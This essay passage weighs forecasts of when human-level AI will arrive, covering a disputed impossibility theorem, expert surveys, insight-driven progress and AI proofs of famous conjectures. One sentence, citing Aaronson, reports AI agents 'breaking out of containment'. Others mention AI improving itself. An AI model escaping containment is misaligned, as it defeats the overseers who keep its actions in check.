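A mathematical proof that nobody can build human-level AI with a feasible amount of computation would be much stronger than any of this. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have one for AI that learns from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and tries to produce human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition:

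chance of human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| the number that would count as human-like in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat guessing by a margin, ε, which can be small and can even shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of their size. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time. This is a very low standard for human-like AI, yet the paper's Ingenia Theorem states that the task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is intractable. This means the computation required soon becomes hopelessly large as situations get more complex.

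The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Given strings of bits, each paired with one extra bit, the task is to decide whether some short, fast program always predicts the extra bit from the string or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose a machine could solve AI-by-Learning, and somebody fed it the strings. If a short program predicts the bit, the machine will find one that beats chance, and a test on fresh strings will confirm it. If no short program predicts the bit, whatever the machine produces will fail the test. The machine would therefore solve a puzzle that no feasible machine can solve, so it can't exist.

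Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The strings in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, while the examples in Dr. Ingenia's problem come from human beings. If the situations are chess positions, for instance, people's moves obey the rules of chess. A machine could be very good at learning human behaviour but useless at the puzzle. The proof uses the same symbol for both sources of examples, and it works only if the machine can learn from any source. It was already well known that no machine can do this, and this is little evidence about whether a machine can learn from a particular source.

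Guerzhoy showed that the argument, if it were sound, would also apply to image recognition. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so anyone could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and prove that no computer can feasibly learn to recognise what they show. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

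A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some part of it that is hard to learn. People can, for example, carry out calculations designed to be practically impossible to reverse, such as the ones that scramble passwords. But they usually do this with pen and paper, and the calculation may be easy for a machine to learn if it is also given the intermediate steps. Somebody has probably already written a program for it, too. A proof would also have to account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to images, and nobody has ruled out a design similarly suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

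Even a repaired version wouldn't rule out human-level AI. The theorem is about imitating people, but human-level AI only has to do their work. Companies now train models partly by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need human examples. The theorem also describes how fast the required computation grows, which doesn't establish how much is needed for situations of the size people face.

Van Rooij and Guest still hold this position. In a 2026 paper, listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, they cite the 2024 theorem and describe AI systems as decoys that can't reliably approximate the full range of human thought. As it stands, the theorem gives no reason to expect a long delay, because it would apply equally to things machines have already learned.

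### Forecasts with a later median

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, holds a much less extreme view. His median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to Ord's Forethought essay. In 2023 Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their spreads overlapped a good deal. Since then Erdil has moved his forecast earlier and Kokotajlo has moved his later.

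A panel of experts gave similar answers. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, which only has to match people and may be expensive.

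According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts gave a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. News reports tend to omit this assumption, but it matters because an expert who gives an 80% chance this century, and half of that by 2050, gives only a 40% chance by 2050.

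The table shows the result without the assumption, alongside a June forecast from *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Panel's experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Panel's experts, without that assumption | About 2042 | About 2057 | Between 2065 and 2100 |

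The medians in the first and last rows are 23 years apart, but the two forecasts overlap. The experts' figures imply a 20% chance by 2039, and Alexander gives a 25% chance that the wait will last beyond 2045.

The experts probably disagree more than the table suggests, because it shows only the median answer to each question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

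The wording of the question also complicates the answers, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed an error in an earlier report, which the institute corrected. The error came from a question framed in terms of what the panel would later think. The 2026 answers also came before METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and before the AI proofs that impressed Aaronson. The panel may well give earlier dates if the institute asks again.

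### Reasons to expect decades

A forecaster can justify a later median by naming something that AI can't yet do and giving a reason to think it will take a while, without proving that anything is impossible.

The ability most often cited as missing from current AI is learning on the job. The numbers adjusted during a model's training normally stay fixed afterward, so the model can use what it reads during a task but doesn't build up skill over months as an employee does. Noeri, a company working on the problem, says most AI is "trained once and then frozen" in a statement that Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter in 2026. Its founders say their earlier research showed that models can learn after deployment and make new discoveries that way.

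The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median estimate is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. So someone can think this ability is essential and missing, and still expect it within a few years. To expect it around 2045 instead, they must also judge that the existing lines of research will fail and that a replacement will come slowly. To be confident that it won't arrive before 2126, they would need a reason why no method will work by then, and nobody has offered one.

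Sceptics also point to AI's uneven performance. Alexander thinks that AI is in a sense already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, because it can answer questions in quantum physics that demand more intelligence than most jobs do. But it still can't do many of those jobs, which suggests that they depend on something else. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has suggested that language models "can't jump", meaning that they combine known ideas well but don't make truly new leaps.

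This kind of claim has not held up well in mathematics. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in January 2026 that the models were at about the level of a contest problem. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto (2026) considers that assessment obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture from 1946. Litt later conceded a major bet about what AI could do. He still thinks the models can't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but he expects that to change in "(not too much) time" (quoted in Noahpinion, *The end of the age of heroes*). A weakness in today's models is therefore poor evidence that human-level AI is decades away, unless there is also some sign that the weakness isn't shrinking.

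Slow experiments are a more durable obstacle. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI's recent successes are concentrated in deductive fields, where thinking alone can settle a question. Physics depends on experiments to decide between theories that are all possible on paper, and faster thinking doesn't make an experiment run faster. If one five-year drug trial has to follow another, even a researcher who thinks infinitely fast must wait ten years for the result.

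Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has a similar list of what is left. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his view that, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the remaining hurdles to outperforming the best people everywhere are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence. Wang doesn't think these hurdles will take long, because he expects AI to be able to automate AI research and improve itself. A sceptic could accept the same list and still expect them to take decades, since know-how is often unwritten and companies are slow to reorganise their work.

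These obstacles delay the effects of human-level AI more than its arrival. Human scientists have to wait for experiments too, so an AI that waits just as long can still do their job as well as they do. Experiments delay the arrival of human-level AI only where the AI needs their results to learn, as with Ord's café. A forecast for automation should therefore be later than one for ability, and the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite does show a large gap. Its median was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues take to require economic deployment as well. But they also report that rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so the 69-year gap is not a reliable measure of how slowly companies adopt AI.

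Some forecasts are late partly for reasons other than the abilities AI still lacks. *Updating my AI timelines*, an older forecast, gave a median of 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, although its most likely date was around 2035. Its author had allowed for governments agreeing to slow down, for unrelated catastrophes, and for a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong about the subject. Without these allowances, the author would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. So at least eight years of the delay came from allowances that someone with short timelines could also make. They are a good reason to give some probability to much later dates, but not to be confident that human-level AI is far off.

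Sceptics have moved their forecasts much earlier. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of human-level AI in the next thirty years, but many now expect it in ten or twenty. Forecast revisions have also changed direction, however. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked a group of forecasters and found that only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Extrapolating from the 2025 revisions would therefore have predicted the wrong direction for the next ones.

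## Whether the time of a discovery can be predicted

People who agree about how fast computers and test scores are improving can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Often they disagree about whether it requires a discovery nobody has made yet, and about whether anyone could predict when that discovery will happen.

### Popper's argument and its gap

The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody could predict when a discovery will be made. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, so the course of history can't be predicted either. The second step is almost a matter of logic, because a forecaster has to state a discovery to predict it fully, and anyone who can state it already has it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre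 later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents it.

This shows that nobody can predict the content of a discovery in full, but a forecaster of AI only needs the date. Someone who uses a known method to split a very large number into its prime factors on a computer can say roughly when it will finish without knowing the factors. The people who extrapolated the strength of chess programs to 1997 didn't know how the winning machine would work either. Popper also argued that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results, because it would have the prediction only once it had the results. That argument doesn't rule out predicting the date either.

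Part of Popper's point still holds. The factoring forecast works because people know the method and can count the steps that remain. If nobody knows the method, forecasters can't count the steps and have to use indirect evidence, such as how long people took to solve similar problems.

### Insight and grind

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call these two situations grind and insight. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem with confidence that they will be enough. A problem needs insight if hard work alone won't solve it and somebody has to have an unexpected idea. They thought people could usually predict grind quite well, and gave Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as the extreme case. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved after a century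 and a half, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. If AI was about as hard, they thought, forecasts of when it would arrive needed much larger error bars.

The distinction is one of degree, as they say in a footnote. Moore's law also depended on many inventions, but so many engineers were working on so many parts of the problem that the irregularities averaged out. Suppose human-level AI requires one big idea, researchers are equally likely to find it in any year, and the average wait is twenty years. The 80% interval for the wait is then 2 to 46 years. If it instead requires twenty small ideas, found one after another and each taking a year on average, the average wait is still twenty years, but the interval shrinks to about 14 to 26 years.

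A forecaster in 2012 could not have predicted when the transformer or reasoning models would arrive. Large-scale training looks like mostly routine work, and the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Smith (2026) summarises in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, credits the chief advances of the past five years in generative AI to the use of ever more data and computing power. But that scaling relied on the invention of the transformer, and the faster progress since 2024 came with reasoning models.

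So progress in training has come from laborious work on approaches that a few insights opened up. Extrapolating this trend is fairly safe if no further insight is needed. Otherwise, extrapolation assumes that the next insight will arrive about as quickly as the last few did, and two or three cases are too few for irregularities in their timing to average out. The AI100 report adds that scaling is now running into limits on data and computing power.

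AI researchers are divided on whether another insight is necessary. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought such a system needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 66% thought such a system already existed or would within five years. The two majorities have to overlap, so at least 18% must think both that a breakthrough is needed and that the system will exist within five years, if it doesn't already. Some of them may believe that the breakthrough has already happened, but the others are predicting that it will happen within five years.

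### Estimating ordinary software

Software managers routinely forecast when programs will be finished, but J. P. Lewis argued in 2001 that no objective method for doing so can exist. He started from algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No program can calculate this for every output. Suppose one could. A programmer could then use it to write a second program that goes through all possible strings of bits in order, measures each, and prints the first whose complexity is over a million bits. If the second program is only 10,000 bits long, then 10,000 bits are enough to produce a string that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the measuring program can't exist.

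Lewis reasoned that if the complexity of a programming job is the length of the shortest program that does it, nobody can calculate that complexity from a description of the job. He concluded that nobody can calculate the development time or objectively measure a programmer's productivity either. He was answering vendors who claimed to have objective estimating methods, and he didn't say that all estimates were useless.

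The theorem rules out a method that works for every job. Most jobs resemble earlier ones, and they require a working program rather than the shortest one. A manager who has built six payroll systems can estimate the seventh without measuring its algorithmic complexity. As with the Ingenia Theorem, a limit on what can work for all possible cases is weak evidence about one particular case.

The record of real projects is more useful than the theorem. In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 information technology projects ran 27% over budget on average. About one project in six went over by an average of 200%, and those projects also took almost 70% longer than planned. This implies that the other five-sixths finished slightly under budget on average. An ordinary project therefore goes roughly to plan, and that one-sixth accounts for the whole average overrun. Managers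 usually can't tell beforehand which projects these will be, or they would not have approved the budgets.

If people miss by this much on systems whose purpose they can write down, a forecast for human-level AI, a program nobody can specify, should have an even longer tail. Managers' estimates for such systems can't be applied to human-level AI, because managers make them by splitting a job into parts that resemble parts they have built before, and nobody can split up a program without some idea of what is in it. Whether a problem can be split up is one of the things that Armstrong and colleagues say determine how good expert judgement is.

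Training removes part of this difficulty, because nobody has to specify the program. But someone still has to find a test of success, and much intellectual work has no known test. A project manager asked today when human-level AI will arrive would have to estimate how long it will take to find such tests, with no similar past projects to go by.

### Hilbert's three problems

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of whether people can predict when an insight will come, because mathematicians state their problems exactly, record when they posed them, and can tell when they have solved them.

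In a lecture in the early 1920s, David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of his time, predicted how many of his listeners would live to see proofs of three open problems. MIRI's 2013 essay cites the prediction from a 1980 book by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham. Hilbert said that probably everyone present would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third cube, and likewise for every higher power. None would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

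The proofs came in the reverse order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the supposedly hopeless one within a few years, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it.

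Three problems can be solved in only six orders, so a random guess would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. The story therefore doesn't prove that experts know nothing about difficulty, but it does show that one of the best-informed people alive misjudged the timing by a century in one case and, for the easiest of the three, by at least the lifetime of his youngest listener.

Someone who ignored the mathematics altogether would have done better. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people had proposed and settled each one. The share still open falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of about a hundred years:

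share still open after t years = 2^(−t/100)

This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.7%, meaning that a conjecture still open at the start of a year has about a 0.7% chance of being resolved that year. By this formula, 31% of conjectures should still be open after 167 years, the age at which the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, and 8% after about 357 years, the age at which Fermat's last theorem was proved. The timing of each of Hilbert's three results would therefore not have been very surprising.

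The formula fills the gap in Popper's argument because it forecasts when a problem will be solved without requiring any knowledge of how. But the forecast is very wide, with an 80% interval of 15 to about 330 years for a new conjecture. The predicted dates are also probably too late for ordinary problems, since a question answered in a month never becomes a famous conjecture. And under a constant hazard rate, a problem that has been open for 150 years has the same expected wait as one posed yesterday.

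### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

The rate was constant only while much the same people worked on the problems, and that changed in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. On 8 September the company announced that AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, and comes with a Lean proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

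Several groups had forecast an event of this kind. Todd (2026) reports two of the forecasts in the table, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The others come from Murphy and colleagues, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

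| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a survey | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | 2025 | AI solves a problem of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |
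| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | June 2026 | AI alone solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | 10% |

The AI researchers' median forecast put the event about thirty years away, and it happened after 21 months. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey, part of a series that AI Impacts has run since 2016, analysed 1,580 answers from people who had published at leading venues. It adds that the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at such venues, so the people best placed to judge were the most likely to be missing.

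No single row in the table proves that a forecaster reasoned badly. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and the Metaculus question is still open because it requires publication in a journal. But all six forecasts missed in the same direction, probably for a shared reason. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. That belief was reasonable, and Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as their example on the same grounds. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted something like the actual pace. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

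In 2025 Tao told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 results at once. Tao had predicted a surge of solutions, but he expected the most famous one about 25 years later than it came. The number of problems solved in a year is easier to predict because it averages over thousands of attempts, whereas the date of a single solution depends on the peculiarities of that problem.

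### How far computation can replace insight

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a measure that connects insight with grind. He describes it among the comments that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) collected in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Take the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, and write it as a string of k bits. Someone without the hints can still succeed by trying every possible string, so the difficulty is roughly

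difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to work out the proof once the hints are right. Gowers's measure is a relative of the algorithmic complexity that Lewis used, with experts' knowledge taken for granted. A proof that needs insight has a large k. One that needs only grind has a small k, though t may be enormous.

On this measure, people can replace insight with computation, but each extra bit of hint doubles the number of strings to try, so a thousand times as many attempts make up for only about ten bits. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that 10,000 AI agents were working on the problem in the final stage and that the computation cost millions of dollars, about a thousand times what the company had spent on earlier mathematical results. The agents took 88 hours.

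The company had not picked Navier–Stokes in advance. After hearing rumours that a competitor had solved Millennium problems, it set a newly trained model to work on all six that were still open, then concentrated its computing power on the one that showed unexpected promise. With so much computing power available, the work looked like grind throughout, but the people paying for it couldn't have known which problem would be solved. Nobody can work out k for a problem before somebody has solved it, so Lewis's difficulty matters in practice here.

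How much of the insight came from machines is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge for months on related equations, said that OpenAI took up the problem only after word of their research had spread, and that it used the same unusual approach. OpenAI denied that it had access to their work. If the approach did reach OpenAI's researchers by rumour, then a person gave the agents the most valuable part of the hint, and the result is weaker evidence that spending money can produce insight.

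Gowers thought an expert would have needed only fairly short hints to solve the unit distance problem. The problem is to determine how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Erdős believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the AI found arrangements in which it grows faster than he had thought possible. The hints would have been to look for a counterexample, then to generalise Erdős's construction to richer number systems. Gowers admitted that he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He at first misheard that the AI had proved it, and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

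He expected the relief to be temporary, and in May he bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The Riemann hypothesis was settled six months after the unit distance conjecture, this time with a proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which people "had toyed with" but never put together. Keating thought at first glance that Alpöge's proof was doing something completely different. Tao had said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected.

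Mathematicians are still reading the 17 million lines, so nobody can say yet whether he was right. If he was, people working with AI can now produce the rarest kind of insight. Otherwise, the standard example of a problem that needs insight needed less of it than the experts believed. Neither case helps predict when the next insight will come, because good judges looked at the problem months before it was solved and expected it to last for decades.

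There is still a gap between the problems AI can be relied on to solve and the rest. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts AI's success rate on well-defined research problems at 90%, yet by the autumn people and machines had solved only ten of the 49 open problems listed with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. AI solved five of them alone. The problems' rated importance was no guide to which would fall:

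| Rated importance | Solved | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

At AI Impacts' historical rate, about one conjecture from a list of 49 famous ones would be resolved every three years, though the sample is small and importance is not the same as difficulty.

### Why insiders are surprised

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that breakthroughs look distant until very shortly before they happen, even to the people about to make them. In one of his examples, Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one.

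Yudkowsky's explanation, as in his reply to Aaronson, is that a person who says a discovery is fifty years away usually means only that he can't see how to make it, which may be just as true two years before somebody does. Outsiders are even less able to predict a breakthrough, because it depends on what the best-informed people know and not on what is common knowledge in the field. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He thought that anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do in ten years should readily be able to list things it will be unable to do in two.

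He concluded that there would be no fire alarm for human-level AI. When an alarm sounds, everyone in a building knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, but people look at their calm neighbours and stay. He expected the signs of human-level AI to be like smoke, so that people could always argue about them.

The events of 2026 support much of this. On 16 April the mathematician Thomas Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to show that they weren't all easy. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and the unit distance problem was solved a month later. Before Alpöge's announcement, a few people also had better information than any public forecaster, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent months privately sharing a 900-page draft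 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Superforecasters who had presumably never heard of the draft were giving a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mathematicians are still checking the proof.

Yudkowsky was also roughly right about the alarm. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving Millennium problems. By September both had happened, and he complains that people now name some new feat as the one that would change their minds. They could reply that a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still struggle to plan a wedding, as Understanding AI points out.

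As in the later supplement, Yudkowsky chose the cases, and nobody collects the remarks of people who said "fifty years" about something that then took fifty years or never came. Fermi's case is also weaker than it sounds, because he gave a 10% chance that the chain reaction was possible rather than ruling it out.

A more basic problem is that a technology can arrive soon after a correct estimate that it is decades away. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds. Likewise, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the right estimate of the average wait is fifty years every year, including the last. About one in 25 such technologies will arrive within two years of a correct fifty-year estimate. Given how many things inventors were attempting around 1900, a few cases like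 Wright's were bound to turn up even if everyone was forecasting as well as possible.

Yudkowsky can accept most of this. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it really was decades away. He was attacking confidence in a long delay, which the die doesn't justify either. But the argument gives no reason to think that a technology is close because experts call it distant. To show that, someone would have to count how many of all the technologies that experts have called distant came early.

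Predictions of a discovery can also be too early, as with fusion power. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station runs on it. The Sun proves that fusion is possible, just as the brain proves that thinking is, and physicists already understood the basic reaction when Bhabha made his prediction. They knew far more about what they were trying to build than anyone knows about human-level AI, yet his prediction was wrong by at least half a century.

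Fusion was late mainly because of grind, which is supposed to be the predictable part. Researchers knew they had to keep an extremely hot gas confined for long enough, but it kept escaping in ways they had not foreseen. Money also mattered. An American plan of 1976 gave a different date for each level of funding, from around 1990 for the highest to never for the lowest, and later budgets fell below even the lowest level. Forecasting grind therefore partly means forecasting spending. AI spending has so far grown, so fusion's delay is a better guide to what would happen in AI if the money stopped than to what will happen while it keeps growing.

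## What probabilities are reasonable when evidence is thin

A forecaster who can't predict when a discovery will come still has to spread the probability over the years. The usual advice is to allow for more uncertainty, which moves some of the probability to later dates and some to earlier ones. Many people take the advice to mean only moving the date back.

### What added uncertainty does

Suppose someone's forecast for human-level AI has a median of 20 years from now and is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. A lognormal forecast has a long right tail, like most real timelines. The chance of arrival within t years is

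chance = Φ(ln(t ÷ 20) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the log standard deviation, which measures how unsure the forecaster is. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its centre. The wait has about a two-thirds chance of being between 12 and 33 years if σ is 0.5, and between 4.5 and 90 years if σ is 1.5.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 5 years | 0.3% | 18% |
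| Arrival within 10 years | 8% | 32% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival within 40 years | 92% | 68% |
| Wait of more than 80 years | 0.3% | 18% |
| Most likely wait | 16 years | 2 years |
| Average wait | 23 years | 62 years |

The wider forecast isn't an extreme one. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years corresponds to a σ of about 1.4.

Tripling σ raises the chance of arrival within five years from about 0.3% to 18%, and raises the chance of a wait beyond 80 years by the same amount. Bostrom's claim that ignorance counts equally against both kinds of confidence is therefore true in this example. But the forecast is symmetric only in ratios, since five years is a quarter of the median and 80 years is four times the median. In years, the wider forecast is skewed late, with an 18% chance that human-level AI will arrive more than 15 years before the median and a 35% chance that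 it will arrive more than 15 years after.

The average wait has nearly tripled while the most likely wait has dropped from 16 years to 2, so people can describe the same change as a longer wait or a shorter one.

The result also depends on keeping the median fixed. If the forecaster keeps the average at 23 years instead, tripling σ lowers the median to about 7 years and raises the chance of arrival within five years to 40%. A forecaster who becomes less sure still has to decide which of these numbers to keep fixed.

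With the median fixed, the wider forecast gives a probability closer to 50% for every period in the table. Someone who thought arrival within ten years very unlikely should now consider it more likely, and someone nearly certain of arrival within forty years should be less certain.

### Equal shares for equal ignorance

Someone with no forecast to widen might give every possibility the same probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability in roughly this way, as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who disliked the idea, gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that people should assign equal probability to alternatives when they know no reason to favour any of them. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a probability of one third.

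Giving each alternative an equal probability causes trouble when people can list the alternatives in more than one way. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about something's colour, reasons that it is either red or not red, and gives red a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives one half to black and one half to blue, so the three probabilities add up to one and a half.

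Listing every colour separately would avoid this, but the values of a continuous quantity can't all be listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than six inches. If every face area is equally likely, a quarter do, and if every volume is equally likely, an eighth do.

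Dates raise the same problem as the cubes. Suppose three people agree that human-level AI is between one and a hundred years away, but say they have no idea when in that range it will arrive.

| What the person treats as equally likely | Chance of arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|
| Every year from 1 to 100 | 9% |
| Every tenfold span (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years) | 50% |
| Every speed, from 1% to 100% of the remaining work per year | 91% |

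Nobody in the table has any evidence that the others lack. They differ only in which quantity they claim to be ignorant about.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to fix the principle of indifference by requiring people to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where they have the same knowledge. Someone with no idea of the scale of the wait should then get the same answer whether they measure it in months or centuries. Only a distribution that gives every tenfold span of time equal probability meets this requirement. But it also makes a wait of one to ten days as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred years, so it needs an earliest plausible date. It also needs a latest one, because infinitely many tenfold spans can't all have the same positive probability.

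These probabilities depend heavily on the limits chosen. If the latest date is a thousand years away instead of a hundred, equal weight per year gives about a 0.9% chance of arrival within ten years, and equal weight per tenfold span gives 33%. Equal weight per year also gives a 90% chance of a wait of more than a century, well over Muehlhauser's limit of 70%. Spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years is therefore a confident forecast of a long delay, even if it feels neutral.

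In one case from physics, experiments settled how to divide the possibilities. If two particles can each be in either of two states, and it matters which particle is which, there are four arrangements. The particles share a state in two of them, so the chance that they share one is a half. Swapping two photons makes no difference, so they have only three arrangements, and the chance is two-thirds. Electrons can't share a state, so the chance is zero. Physicists could not have worked out which count was right from ignorance alone, and AI forecasters have no comparable experiment to rely on.

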